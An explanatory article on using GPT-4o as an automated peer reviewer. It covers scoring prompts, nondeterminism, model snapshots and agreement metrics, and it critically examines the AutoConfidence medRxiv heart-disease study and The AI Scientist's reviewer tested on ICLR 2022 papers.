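# GPT-4o as an automated peer reviewer of preprints: how the scoring works and how far to trust it

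## Peer review, preprints and scoring by a language model

Peer review is the practice of having specialists examine a research manuscript before a journal or conference publishes it. An editor first decides whether the manuscript is worth reviewing, and rejects many at this stage. The rest go to a few reviewers, often two or three, who write down what they think is wrong with the work and recommend accepting it, sending it back for changes or rejecting it. The editor makes the final decision. Large computer science conferences run the same process with thousands of reviewers working to one deadline. Acceptance means that a few people who know the subject looked for faults and found none bad enough to stop publication, but it does not certify that a result is true.

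A preprint is a research manuscript that its authors post publicly before journal peer review. Anyone can read it months earlier than the journal version, but nobody outside the team may have checked the methods. A reader from another field will struggle to tell a careful preprint from a careless one. People who write systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the studies on a question, face that problem hundreds of times. Editors face a similar problem with submissions. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, counted 489 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2017 and 11,663 in 2025.

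A large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives, is appealing as a reviewer because it can score a manuscript in seconds. A model reviewer is a language model prompted to score or review a manuscript. In 2025 researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o in this way to score heart-disease preprints on medRxiv, a preprint server for the health sciences. Finding out whether such scores mean anything is harder than producing them, and it starts with what goes into the prompt.

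### The parts of a scoring prompt

The prompt is the text that the model receives. The advice to developers in OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* is to divide it into identity, instructions, examples and context, and a prompt for scoring papers usually follows those lines. Here is a short invented one:

> You are an experienced reviewer for a cardiology journal.
>
> Score the manuscript's originality and methods, each from 1 to 5. For methods, 1 means the design cannot answer the question, 3 means it can but leaves a serious gap, and 5 means a specialist would change nothing important.
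>
> This paper deserves 5 for methods: (full text). This paper deserves 1 for methods: (full text).
>
> Now score this manuscript: (full text).
>
> Reply with two whole numbers separated by a comma.

The prompt's opening line assigns a role. The rubric follows, listing the dimensions to score and any descriptions of the score levels. The invented rubric describes three levels for methods and none for originality, so the prompt doesn't define a 4 for originality. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a form for human reviewers that describes every level. On its ten-point scale, a 6 is marginally above the acceptance threshold, a 5 is marginally below it, and a 1 means "trivial or wrong".

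The two papers with known marks are reference examples. Prompting with a few examples is called few-shot, with one example it is one-shot, and with none it is zero-shot. The model picks up the pattern from the examples in the prompt, without retraining. OpenAI recommends showing a diverse range of inputs, which is hard when each example is a whole paper. One excellent paper and one dreadful paper show the ends of the scale but not the middle. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists overly positive and generic feedback among the known limits of zero-shot prompting. In scores, the overly positive tendency appears as leniency, meaning marks higher than human reviewers give.

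The manuscript comes next, and the output format comes last. The format determines whether the model returns only numbers or writes a review before scoring.

### Why the same prompt returns different scores

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that, given a manuscript to score, the model assigns a probability of 60% to the token "4", 30% to "3" and 10% to "5". Ten runs of the same prompt would then produce about six 4s, three 3s and one 5. If the prompt asks for a written review before the mark, the review is also drawn at random, token by token, and a different word in the first sentence can lead to a different review.

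A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which should produce the same answer every time, but in practice the answer can vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to rounding and to the way servers group requests. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A commercial server processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The number of other people using the service can therefore slightly change the model's probabilities. If "3"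 and "4" are almost equally probable, that is enough to change the mark.

Another setting, the seed, gives some control over the variation, according to OpenAI's *Advanced usage*. More commonly, researchers score each paper several times and average the scores. A model's repeatability is how close its scores are when it scores the same paper again, which can't be estimated if each paper is scored only once. A model can be repeatable without being accurate, as it would be if it gave every paper a 4.

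### GPT-4o and its snapshots

GPT-4o takes in text and images and produces text. Its earliest listed version is dated 13 May 2024. According to OpenAI's product page, *GPT-4o*, the model can handle up to 128,000 tokens at once, enough for a full manuscript and a couple of reference papers. The page lists a price of $2.50 per million input tokens, so reading a 12,000-token manuscript costs three cents.

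GPT-4o is an old model by the standards of late 2026. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it in the API, the interface programs use to send prompts in bulk (OpenAI, 2026).

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model. OpenAI lists three for GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024, and the plain name "gpt-4o" points to one of them. Snapshots of the same model can give different results, so OpenAI tells developers to name the exact one they want. If researchers report only that they used GPT-4o, readers can't tell which snapshot it was.

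The November snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, still works, but OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it will shut the snapshot down on 14 January 2027. It recommends a newer model, gpt-6-luna, as a replacement. After the shutdown, the snapshot will not be available through the standard API, though some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through OpenAI's sales team. Nobody else will be able to use it, because OpenAI has never released the files needed to run it elsewhere.

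Someone who repeats a GPT-4o study in February 2027 can use the same papers and prompt but will need a different model. If the new scores disagree with the old ones, the original finding may have been a fluke or the new model may mark differently, and the repeat alone cannot show which. Others can still check the original analysis if the researchers published every raw score.

### What researchers compare the scores with

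Nothing measures the quality of a paper directly, so every test of a model reviewer relies on a stand-in.

Scores from human reviewers are the most direct measure of a paper's quality. Wu and colleagues criticise them as expensive and subjective, since experts are slow to recruit and disagree with each other. Acceptance decisions are easier to collect because conferences publish thousands of them, but they also depend on how well the paper suits the venue and how many places are left. The organisers of the 2014 NeurIPS machine-learning conference later found that more than a third of the papers they had rejected were published in other high-quality venues.

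The usual proxy for a preprint's quality is whether a journal later publishes it. This measure covers papers whose reviews are not public. But a sound preprint may stay unpublished because its first author changed jobs, an undemanding journal may accept a weak one, and a recent one has hardly had time to get through review. Citations take even longer to accumulate. They also depend on the size of the field and the fame of the authors, and some papers are cited because their errors are interesting.

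Past outcomes used as stand-ins also create a problem called leakage, where the model's training data includes information about what later happened to a paper. OpenAI gives GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff as 1 October 2023. If a preprint from 2020 appeared in a famous journal in 2021, the training data may well contain the journal version, news stories about it and papers that cite it. A high score for that preprint could come from recognition of the paper rather than any assessment of the manuscript, and the test would still count it as a success. This can't happen with a preprint posted and published in 2024. The safest test therefore uses papers whose outcomes came after the cutoff, and other tests should at least report results separately for older and newer papers.

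### Three measures of agreement

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, say a preprint that a journal later published, scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three published preprints score 8, 7 and 5 and two unpublished ones score 6 and 4. The published preprint scores higher in five of the six possible published-unpublished pairs (all but 5 against 6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

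Balanced accuracy applies when the model reviewer gives a verdict instead of a score. It is the average of two shares: the accepted papers judged correctly and the rejected papers judged correctly. If a conference accepted 20 of 100 papers, a program that rejects everything is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is (0% + 100%)/2, or 50%, no better than guessing. A model reviewer that gets 16 of the 20 acceptances and 48 of the 80 rejections right has a balanced accuracy of (80% + 60%)/2, or 70%, although its plain accuracy is only 64%.

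Rank correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of papers, from -1 for exactly reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. The common version, Spearman's, uses the difference *d* between each paper's two ranks. With *n* papers and no ties, it equals 1 - 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² - 1)). If human reviewers rank four papers 1, 2, 3, 4 and the model reviewer ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 - 12/60, or 0.8.

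AUROC and rank correlation depend only on the order of the scores, so a study can report excellent correlation even when the model is very lenient. If human reviewers give four papers 2, 4, 5 and 7 and the model gives them 7, 8, 9 and 10, the rank correlation is 1. But an editor who accepted every paper scoring above 6 would accept all four using the model's scores and only one using the reviewers' scores.

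### How much human reviewers disagree

These numbers mean little unless we know how well human reviewers would do on the same test. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, which in 2021 reviewed a tenth of its papers twice. Beygelzimer and colleagues, who chaired the conference that year, chose the papers at random and made a second copy of each in the reviewing system. They assigned each paper twice the usual number of reviewers and two area chairs, who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision, and then split these people at random between the copies. Neither group knew the other existed. The papers' authors learned of the duplication just before the reviews came out and were told to answer each set independently.

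The committees reached opposite decisions on 203 of the 882 papers in the analysis, or 23.0%. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers, and two committees accepting at random at that rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. The real committees therefore disagreed less often than chance would predict, but their disagreement rate was closer to that of chance than to zero.

The 23% figure also makes the process look more consistent than it was, because most of the agreement was about papers that neither committee accepted. One set of committees accepted 206 papers and the other 195, but only 99 papers were on both lists. About half of the accepted papers (50.6%) would have failed with the other committee. The committees agreed even less on which papers deserved talks or special mention. One set picked 29 and the other 25, with three in common.

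Afterwards the chairs asked the senior reviewers involved what had happened. In 48% of the replies, the reviewers said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. Some disagreements were more serious, because one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or close earlier work that the other had missed. Some authors focused on answering whichever set of reviews looked more hopeful, which may have skewed the results.

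The 2014 version of the experiment gave a similar figure, 43 disagreements in 166 papers. Huang estimates 20–25% disagreement for ICLR between 2017 and 2025, using a statistical model of public review scores instead of duplicated reviews. That may be a little low, since the method put disagreement at 21.9% with four reviewers per paper, while the NeurIPS experiment found 26.6% when withdrawn papers were left out. These figures all come from machine-learning conferences, and medical journals could be better or worse.

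The NeurIPS counts also provide a human benchmark for model reviewers. If we treat one committee's decisions as predictions of the other's and count withdrawn papers as rejected, the balanced accuracy is about 67%. By this measure, a model reviewer that reaches 67% against a single committee's decisions does as well as a second committee would.

The Pearson correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.586. If both averages are equally noisy measures of the same underlying quality, even a reviewer who knew that quality exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.77 (the square root of 0.586) with either committee's average.

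## GPT-4o scores heart-disease preprints on medRxiv

Authors of systematic reviews have to decide whether to include preprints. Excluding them can leave out the newest evidence, but including them all gives studies that have not been peer reviewed the same weight as those that have. *Enabling Inclusive Systematic Reviews* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoConfidence, a tool designed to help with this decision. It estimates how likely a preprint is to be published in a journal, partly from scores that GPT-4o gives the manuscript. The version published in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* in November 2025 renames the tool AutoConfidenceScore.

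There is a good case for using preprints, because most of those that reach a journal change little. Janda, Khetpal and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints*, followed 1,399 preprints first posted in September 2020. Two years later, journals had published 77% of them, a median of six months after posting. Among the clinical studies, the main numerical results were identical in preprint and article in 81% of cases, and the interpretation stayed the same in 96%. But a reader can't tell in advance which preprints will reach a journal with little change.

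### The hand-built confidence score

AutoConfidence developed from an earlier tool that did not use a language model. In *A New Approach for Timely Systematic Reviews of Rapidly Evolving Research*, Tong, Hubbard and colleagues (2021) proposed including every preprint in a review and weighting each by a confidence score, its estimated chance of eventual publication. To calculate the score, they recorded ten features of 158 preprints on COVID-19 treatments, including study type, number of patients, country, citations, downloads and the last author's h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite that person's papers).

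An unpublished preprint may be one that no journal will ever publish, or it may still be under review. To separate the two, Tong and colleagues used a survival cure model, a method that medical statisticians use when some patients will never relapse because treatment has cured them. Here publication takes the place of relapse. The chance that a preprint is still unpublished at time *t* after posting is

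*U*(*t*) = *πS*(*t*) + (1 - *π*)

where *π* is the chance that a journal ever publishes it, and *S*(*t*) is the chance that a preprint destined for publication is still waiting at time *t*. Suppose *π* is 0.6, and half of the preprints destined for publication are still waiting at six months. Then *U* is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4, or 0.7. If only 5% of them are still waiting at two years, *U* falls to 0.43.

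The formula also implies that the longer a preprint has gone unpublished, the less likely it is to get into a journal. At six months, 70 of every 100 preprints are still unpublished and 30 of those 70 will be published later, so an unpublished preprint has a 43% chance of getting into a journal. At two years, 43 are still unpublished and only 3 of them will be published later, so the chance is 7%.

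Both parts of the model depend on the preprint's features, *x*. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a number between 0 and 1, *π* = exp(*xγ*)/(1 + exp(*xγ*)). A Cox model, the standard tool for waiting times, gives *S*(*t*) = *S*₀(*t*)^exp(*xβ*), where *S*₀ is a baseline waiting curve. The weights *γ* and *β* are separate, so a feature can raise the chance of publication without making it happen sooner.

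The confidence score separated published from unpublished preprints very well. *Confidence score* (Tong, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reported an AUROC of 0.95 on 146 preprints about COVID-19 treatments. *Incorporating Preprints in Systematic Reviews* (Tong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported 0.89 on 146 preprints with an earlier closing date, predicting each one with a model fitted to the other 145. Journals had published only 23 of the preprints in the second set, very few for estimating the effects of ten features.

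The same 2025 paper reports a test of the score in two meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies into one estimate. Both concerned drugs whose effect on COVID-19 deaths later became much clearer. The table shows the relative risk of death; a figure below 1 means fewer deaths with the drug. The last row shows the average result from repeated random selections of preprints, in which each preprint's probability of being included equaled its score.

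| Studies pooled | Hydroxychloroquine | Corticosteroids |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles only | 1.49 | 1.10 |
| Articles and all preprints | 1.37 | 1.01 |
| Articles and preprints scoring at least 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Articles and preprints weighted by score | 1.02 | 1.05 |

Hydroxychloroquine does not work, so its figure should be close to 1, and weighting by the confidence score brought it there. Corticosteroids probably save lives in severe cases, so their figure should be below 1. For corticosteroids, weighting by the score gave a slightly worse answer than including every preprint, though the margins of error are much wider than the differences.

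More worryingly, the only randomised trial among the seven corticosteroid preprints had a confidence score of 0.000, although randomised trials give the best evidence on whether a drug works. The only randomised trial among the hydroxychloroquine preprints scored 0.996. Tong and colleagues explain that time on the server, sample size, early citations and the last author's h-index also affect the score. Those factors make sense for predicting publication, but a reviewer would want both trials in the analysis.

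The other problem was labour, since people had to extract the features by hand. AutoConfidence replaces much of that work with software, including GPT-4o.

### From 2,162 preprints to 1,083

Yang and colleagues searched medRxiv for preprints posted before 1 September 2023, using terms such as "heart disease", "stroke" and "blood pressure", and found 2,162. They used a program to check each preprint's medRxiv page for a journal publication, and took the publication dates from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. They counted publications up to 4 January 2025, so even the newest preprint had 16 months to reach a journal. The median wait was about six months, so this was a reasonable allowance.

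They then kept a published preprint only if its journal ranked in the top quarter of its field and had an impact factor of at least 5 (roughly five citations a year per recent article). They also removed duplicates and records with missing data. This left 698 unpublished preprints and 385 published ones, 1,083 in all.

Half of the original preprints had dropped out, and the paper does not break the losses down by reason. Many had probably appeared in ordinary journals. The median impact factor in Janda and colleagues' sample was 5.0, so the impact-factor requirement would remove about half of the published preprints. Llor, Moragas and Maier (2022), in *Evaluation of Publication of COVID-19–Related Articles Initially Presented as Preprints*, found that 47.5% of the published preprints they studied had appeared in top-quarter journals, so the ranking requirement would also remove about half.

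Yang and colleagues wanted extreme cases so that the two groups would differ clearly in quality. They write that the journal filter applied only to training and does not reflect how reviewers would use the tool. However, they tested the tool by five-fold cross-validation, which divides one sample into five parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other four, so every test paper also came from the filtered sample. The results show how well the tool separates papers in leading journals from unpublished ones, but not how it treats papers between those extremes.

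Some of the 698 "unpublished" preprints had probably appeared in journals, because preprint servers miss some publications. *PreprintToPaper dataset* describes a manuscript that a journal published in September 2020 but that the biology server bioRxiv still lists as only a preprint. Two checks of bioRxiv cited in *Day-to-day discovery of preprint–publication links* found missing links for 37.5% of 120 preprints and 7.6% of 12,788. If the lower rate held for medRxiv, which was launched by the same organisation as bioRxiv, about 50 of the 698 would have the wrong label. Janda and colleagues searched Google for publications that medRxiv had missed, but Yang and colleagues mention no such search. Random mislabelling would make the two groups look more alike, so on this count the study may slightly understate how well the scores work.

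### Inside the prompt

Yang and colleagues gave the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-11-20 the full text of one preprint at a time, with a prompt that they print in their supplement. They instructed GPT-4o to act as a "highly stringent" peer reviewer for a cardiology journal and to give marks from 1 to 10 for originality, significance, quality of expression, depth of research and interest to readers. The prompt then includes one good and one bad reference example, followed by the manuscript to score. GPT-4o must return only the five marks, so it writes no review before scoring.

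The word "stringent" looks like an attempt to prevent leniency. It is impossible to tell whether it worked, because the study has no human scores for the same preprints.

The rubric in the scoring prompt consists of the names of the dimensions, although Yang and colleagues describe the prompt as detailed. It doesn't define a 4 or a 7 for depth of research, or explain what depth means. One dimension has two names, "quality of expression" in the instructions and "Quality of Presentation" in the output format. Only the two reference examples can therefore show what the scores mean. The supplement has placeholders in place of these examples, and the paper doesn't identify them, so another team could copy the instructions but not the complete prompt.

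The prompt also tells the model to differentiate the articles as much as possible and not to "give similar scores to each article". GPT-4o handles each request separately and has no record of the marks it gave earlier preprints, so it can't compare the preprints with one another, only with the two examples. The instruction might push marks towards the ends of the scale, or it might have no effect. Scoring the same preprints without it would have shown which.

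For a systematic review, the rubric's biggest gap is that it has no dimension for sound methods. Depth of research comes closest, but a long and elaborate analysis can rest on a badly chosen comparison group. The rubric also scores originality and interest to readers, which matter much less to someone pooling drug trials than to a journal editor, since the fifth trial of a drug may be as useful to the pool as the first. The rubric is therefore better suited to predicting journal success than to appraising evidence.

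### The marks

Preprints that reached leading journals got higher average marks on all five dimensions.

| Dimension | Published | Unpublished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of research | 7.42 | 6.31 | 1.11 |
| Significance | 6.95 | 6.01 | 0.94 |
| Interest to readers | 5.99 | 5.11 | 0.88 |
| Originality | 6.33 | 5.47 | 0.86 |
| Quality of presentation | 5.23 | 4.70 | 0.53 |

Each gap is statistically significant (p < 0.001), meaning that chance would rarely produce one so large if the two groups had the same true average. But with hundreds of papers in each group, even a modest gap is significant. The AUROC is more useful because it better indicates how much the groups overlap.

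The gaps for originality, significance and interest are almost the same size. This may be because GPT-4o's five marks for each preprint all reflect a single overall assessment, or because papers that are good in one way tend to be good in others. The correlations between the five marks would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not report them.

### Turning the marks into a prediction

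Yang and colleagues entered the marks into two statistical models. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random selection of the data. A tree sorts a paper through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether its depth mark is above 6.5 and then whether its originality mark is above 5.5, until the paper is placed in a group of training papers with similar marks. The tree's prediction is the share of that group that was published.

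For the forest, they removed another 44 preprints that journals had published within three months of posting. Those were probably close to acceptance when posted. That left 1,039 papers, 341 published and 698 unpublished.

The forest reached an AUROC of 0.692 (95% confidence interval 0.663 to 0.729) using only GPT-4o's five marks. If its predictions, on a suitable scale, form bell curves of equal width for published and unpublished preprints, this AUROC means that the centres are about 0.7 standard deviations apart and that about a quarter of unpublished preprints rank above the average published one. The marks therefore help predict publication, but far too weakly to decide the outcome for any single manuscript.

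The 0.692 is also a result for the forest, which learned from known outcomes how to combine the five marks. The study doesn't test whether ranking preprints by the average of their marks would do better or worse.

Yang and colleagues next added information from the titles and abstracts. They used MedCPT, a program trained on 255 million pairs of search queries and articles from PubMed, to turn each title and abstract into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar embeddings. They compressed each embedding to four numbers, and adding these raised the AUROC to 0.733. Also adding the number of times people had opened the preprint in its first three months raised it to 0.747.

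The study reports no result for the embeddings without GPT-4o's marks. Four numbers computed from an abstract might predict publication nearly as well on their own, because some subjects and study designs get published more often than others. Sommer, Sunder-Plassmann and colleagues (2023), in *Full publication of preprint articles in prevention research*, found that journals published 71% of cross-sectional studies (surveys of a group at one point in time) within a year but only 32% of studies of diagnostic tests. A program that recognised the study design could forecast publication without judging how well the study was done. A practical drawback of the usage counts is that they take three months to collect, half the typical wait for the journal version.

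The other statistical model was the survival cure model from the earlier confidence score, now with new features. In their main text, Yang and colleagues attribute its AUROC of 0.716 to GPT-4o's scores, but the figure caption lists "Metadata + LLM-driven evaluation scores", and they don't specify which metadata they used. The 0.716 therefore can't count as evidence for the scores alone, unlike the forest's 0.692, for which the caption lists only the evaluation scores. With the embeddings added, the cure model reached 0.731, again with metadata in the caption.

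The cure model also predicts when a preprint will be published. Yang and colleagues assess these predictions with the concordance index, which is like an AUROC for waiting times and measures how often the model puts two preprints in the right order of publication. They report 0.660 without the embeddings and 0.671 with them in the results section, but 0.658 and 0.667 in the abstract and discussion. The discrepancy between the two pairs is trivial, and either pair shows a modest ability to predict timing.

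### Accuracy and the base rate

Yang and colleagues also used a second prompt to ask GPT-4o directly whether the article had the potential to appear in a top-quarter cardiovascular journal, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The prompt included two simplified examples, one published and one not, and information about the authors' institution, so the verdict was not based on the science alone.

GPT-4o was right 68.3% of the time. Yang and colleagues call this a strong baseline, but a program that always answered "unpublished" would do nearly as well, because most of the sample was unpublished. It would be right on 698 of all 1,083 preprints (64.5%), or on 698 of 1,039 (67.2%) if the 44 early publications are excluded.

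| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always "unpublished", 1,083 preprints | 64.5% |
| Always "unpublished", 1,039 preprints | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o's direct verdict | 68.3% |
| Random forest, marks only | 67.6% |
| Random forest, marks and embeddings | 69.4% |
| Random forest, marks, embeddings and usage | 69.3% |
| Cure model without embeddings | 66.2% |
| Cure model with embeddings | 69.8% |

The random forest should be compared with 67.2%, because Yang and colleagues state that they trained and tested it without the 44. Using only the marks, it was right on about 702 of 1,039 preprints, four more than the program that ignores the marks.

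They don't specify which sample GPT-4o's direct verdict was scored on. On the full sample, 68.3% means about 740 correct answers, 42 more than the constant answer. On the smaller sample, it means about 710, a lead of 12. The sampling error on this accuracy is nearly three percentage points either way, so the first lead is probably real and the second could easily be luck. The cure model without embeddings is more accurate than the constant answer on the larger sample but less accurate on the smaller one.

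These accuracies are compatible with an AUROC of 0.692, although they look much worse. With two-thirds of the papers unpublished, a paper needs very good marks before it is more likely to have been published than not. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, even the best possible cutoff would classify only about 70% of the papers correctly.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for published and unpublished preprints, would have been more informative, but it can't be calculated because the paper gives only the overall accuracy. On the full sample, GPT-4o could have reached 68.3% by correctly identifying 20% of the published preprints and 95% of the unpublished ones. Its balanced accuracy would then be 57.5%, and it would be a poor reviewer that rejects nearly every preprint. It could also have reached 68.3% by identifying 60% and 73%, which would give a balanced accuracy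 of 66.5% and make it fairly useful.

People find this kind of forecast hard too. Gordon, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the publication and citation outcomes of COVID-19 preprints*, recruited 49 forecasters, most with experience in the social and behavioural sciences rather than medicine. For 247 preprints that journals had not yet published, the group's average forecasts were right 59% of the time, against 52% for always answering "published". That gain is larger than GPT-4o's over the constant answer on either denominator. However, the forecasters had a different task. They predicted publication in any journal within a year of posting, and their set still included the middling papers, which made prediction harder.

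### Does predicting publication mean measuring quality?

Even if GPT-4o's scores give some information about whether a preprint will be published, the authors' proposed uses require more, because a systematic reviewer wants to know whether a study is sound.

Leaving out papers from ordinary journals makes the result look stronger than it would be in practice. If those papers' marks fell halfway between those of the two extreme groups, the AUROC for separating them from unpublished preprints would be only about 0.60. If they also made up half of all published preprints, the overall AUROC would be about 0.65. The halfway assumption is a guess, but some drop is likely, since the filter was meant to make the groups easier to tell apart.

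Journals also turn papers down for reasons unrelated to soundness, and some authors never submit. Sommer and colleagues asked authors what had happened to 152 unpublished preprints, but only 12 replied, too few for reliable percentages. Seven reported a rejection and three cited a lack of time. The journals' stated reasons included lack of novelty, too few figures or tables, and a poor fit with the journal's scope. Funding also seems to matter. Sommer and colleagues estimated that a preprint with both public and other non-commercial funding had a 77% chance of publication within a year, against 38% for one with no external funding. Well-funded studies may be better on average, but a tool that learned to recognise the signs of a large grant would predict publication without assessing the methods.

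Gordon and colleagues warn that publication in a high-impact journal isn't a reliable sign of good methods either, and neither is a high citation count.

Leakage is harder to rule out because every preprint in the sample was online before GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff in October 2023. The median time from posting to publication was six months, so the training data could also include the journal versions of many of the 385 published papers. Gordon and colleagues seem to have found a similar problem with human forecasters. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.23 for preprints still awaiting publication, but it rose to 0.35 when they added 153 that journals had already published.

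Yang and colleagues had the publication dates needed to compare GPT-4o's scores for papers published before and after the cutoff, but they report no such comparison. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting research, directly tests GPT-4o's knowledge of what happened to papers.

A smaller worry is that some of the published preprints GPT-4o read may already have contained improvements that reviewers had asked for. Authors can replace a medRxiv preprint with a revised version, sometimes after a journal has accepted it. Janda and colleagues excluded preprints updated after acceptance, but Yang and colleagues don't state which version they used. Such improvements can't explain much of the gap, since most preprints in Janda and colleagues' sample had only one version.

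The study also lacks some basic checks on the scores. No human experts scored the preprints, so we can't tell whether a cardiologist would agree that one deserves 8 for depth and another 5. Yang and colleagues report no repeat runs and no run without the two reference examples, although other researchers have tested whether such examples improve scores.

Cost is unlikely to have prevented a second scoring run. If the manuscript and the two examples were each 12,000 tokens long, one prompt would have cost about nine cents at OpenAI's list price, and rescoring the entire sample about $100.

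### What the authors propose

Yang and colleagues acknowledge several of these weaknesses. They tested only research on heart and blood-vessel disease. Their journal criteria may be too strict, they say, because important studies also appear in specialised journals with lower impact factors. They also accept that journal measures are imperfect proxies for quality. GPT-4o scored some dimensions higher than others, which they say may reflect the preprints or a flaw in the method. They suggest testing the method in other medical fields and using broader criteria for a good publication.

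They intend AutoConfidence for the appraisal stage of a systematic review, when reviewers judge the studies they have found. Reviewers could, for example, include only preprints with at least a 70% predicted chance of publication. This is the riskiest proposal, because the percentage depends on the artificial sample, in which only 36% of preprints were published. Janda and colleagues found 77% for medRxiv as a whole. If papers in ordinary journals resembled those in leading ones, a preprint that the tool rated at 30% would have a true chance of about 72% in Janda and colleagues' population. That correction is too large, because the two groups of papers are not that similar. But the tool would probably still underestimate many preprints' chances, and a 70% cutoff would exclude sound studies as a result.

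Researchers could also use the predicted chance as a weight, or check whether a review's conclusion changes when they leave out the low-scoring preprints. The check is safer because readers can see both answers. Weighting can bring back publication bias, which preprints help to counter. Journals tend to favour striking results, so the published studies of a drug can make it look better or worse than it is. Yang and colleagues accept that journal-based measures may reinforce this bias. In the corticosteroid analysis, Tong and colleagues detected publication bias among the 19 journal articles but not among the seven preprints, though seven is a small number for such a test. They added a separate statistical correction for the bias. AutoConfidence has no such correction, and Yang and colleagues did not try the tool in a meta-analysis.

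The most modest proposal is to use GPT-4o's five marks to decide which preprints reviewers read in full first. An AUROC of 0.692 is more useful here, because a wrong guess only delays a paper. With the sample's mix of papers and the same bell-curve assumption, the top-ranked half would contain about 68% of the preprints that end up in leading journals, compared with 50% for a half chosen at random. Reviewers would still have to read the other half to find the rest.

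## GPT-4o with a conference review form: The AI Scientist's reviewer

Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for five marks and no explanation. A more elaborate reviewer based on the same model had existed since August 2024. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, and its university partners built it to judge papers produced by The AI Scientist, their program that uses language models to carry out machine-learning research. The program proposes an idea, writes and runs the code, and writes up the results as a conference paper, for about $15 a paper. It can produce hundreds of papers in a week, too many for its makers to judge by hand.

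In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this reviewer on human-written papers for which a real conference's decisions are public. They report how often it wrongly accepted papers and how often it wrongly rejected them.

### From PDF to verdict

A program extracts the text from the paper's PDF, so GPT-4o never sees the figures. The prompt contains this text, the NeurIPS review form with its guidelines, and instructions to be critical and to give bad scores and reject "if a paper is bad or you are unsure". GPT-4o fills in the form. It lists the paper's strengths and weaknesses, rates its soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score (6 means "weak accept"), and recommends acceptance or rejection.

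The prompt includes one reference example, a review from the ICLR 2022 reviewer guidelines. Lu and colleagues report that it raised accuracy by two percentage points.

GPT-4o then rereads its review and tries to improve it, for up to five rounds, a step the developers call self-reflection. They instruct the model to keep to the spirit of the first review unless it finds glaring problems, so the review is unlikely to change completely. Self-reflection also added two points.

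GPT-4o reviews each paper five times in parallel. It then receives all five reviews and, prompted to act as an area chair, writes one summary review. Combining the reviews did not noticeably improve accuracy, though Lu and colleagues note that it can make the results less variable. They list a temperature of only 0.1, so the five reviews may have been too similar for combining them to help much.

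One review cost 25 to 50 cents. File names in Hugging Face's *AI-Scientist*, a copy of the project's files, identify the snapshot as gpt-4o-2024-05-13.

Lu and colleagues print the review of one machine-written paper, which GPT-4o scored 5 and rejected. Some of its criticisms are sensible, such as the narrow choice of test data and the extra computation required. The review includes a request for more detail about a step that contained a coding mistake, but doesn't identify the mistake. Its list of weaknesses also omits that the paper describes a worse result, an error that grew from 0.090 to 0.093, as a "3.3% improvement". Another criticism is that the paper doesn't clearly explain its "autoencoder aggregator", but the code changes printed for the paper contain nothing of that name. The phrase may have come from the example review in the prompt.

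### The test on 500 conference papers

Lu and colleagues ran the reviewer on 500 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and compared its verdicts with the conference's decisions. In the table, false acceptances are the share of rejected papers the reviewer accepted, and false rejections are the share of accepted papers it rejected. "Own verdict" means GPT-4o's recommendation. For the rows marked "score of 6", the researchers instead used its overall score, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. The last row is the human benchmark from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, excluding the withdrawn papers.

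| Reviewer | False acceptances | False rejections | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no example, own verdict | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, one example, own verdict | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o, no example, score of 6 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o, one example, score of 6 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Second NeurIPS committee | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

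When GPT-4o gave its own verdict, the example made it harsher, so it wrongly accepted fewer papers and wrongly rejected more. Balanced accuracy barely changed, but plain accuracy rose by two points because the conference had rejected most of the papers. The reported benefit of the example therefore comes partly from the mix of papers.

The error rates imply that the conference had rejected about 63% of the sample, so a program that rejected every paper would be right equally often. GPT-4o's best accuracy is 70%, about seven points higher. Lu and colleagues give 59% for a program that rejects everything, which doesn't fit the other rows of their table.

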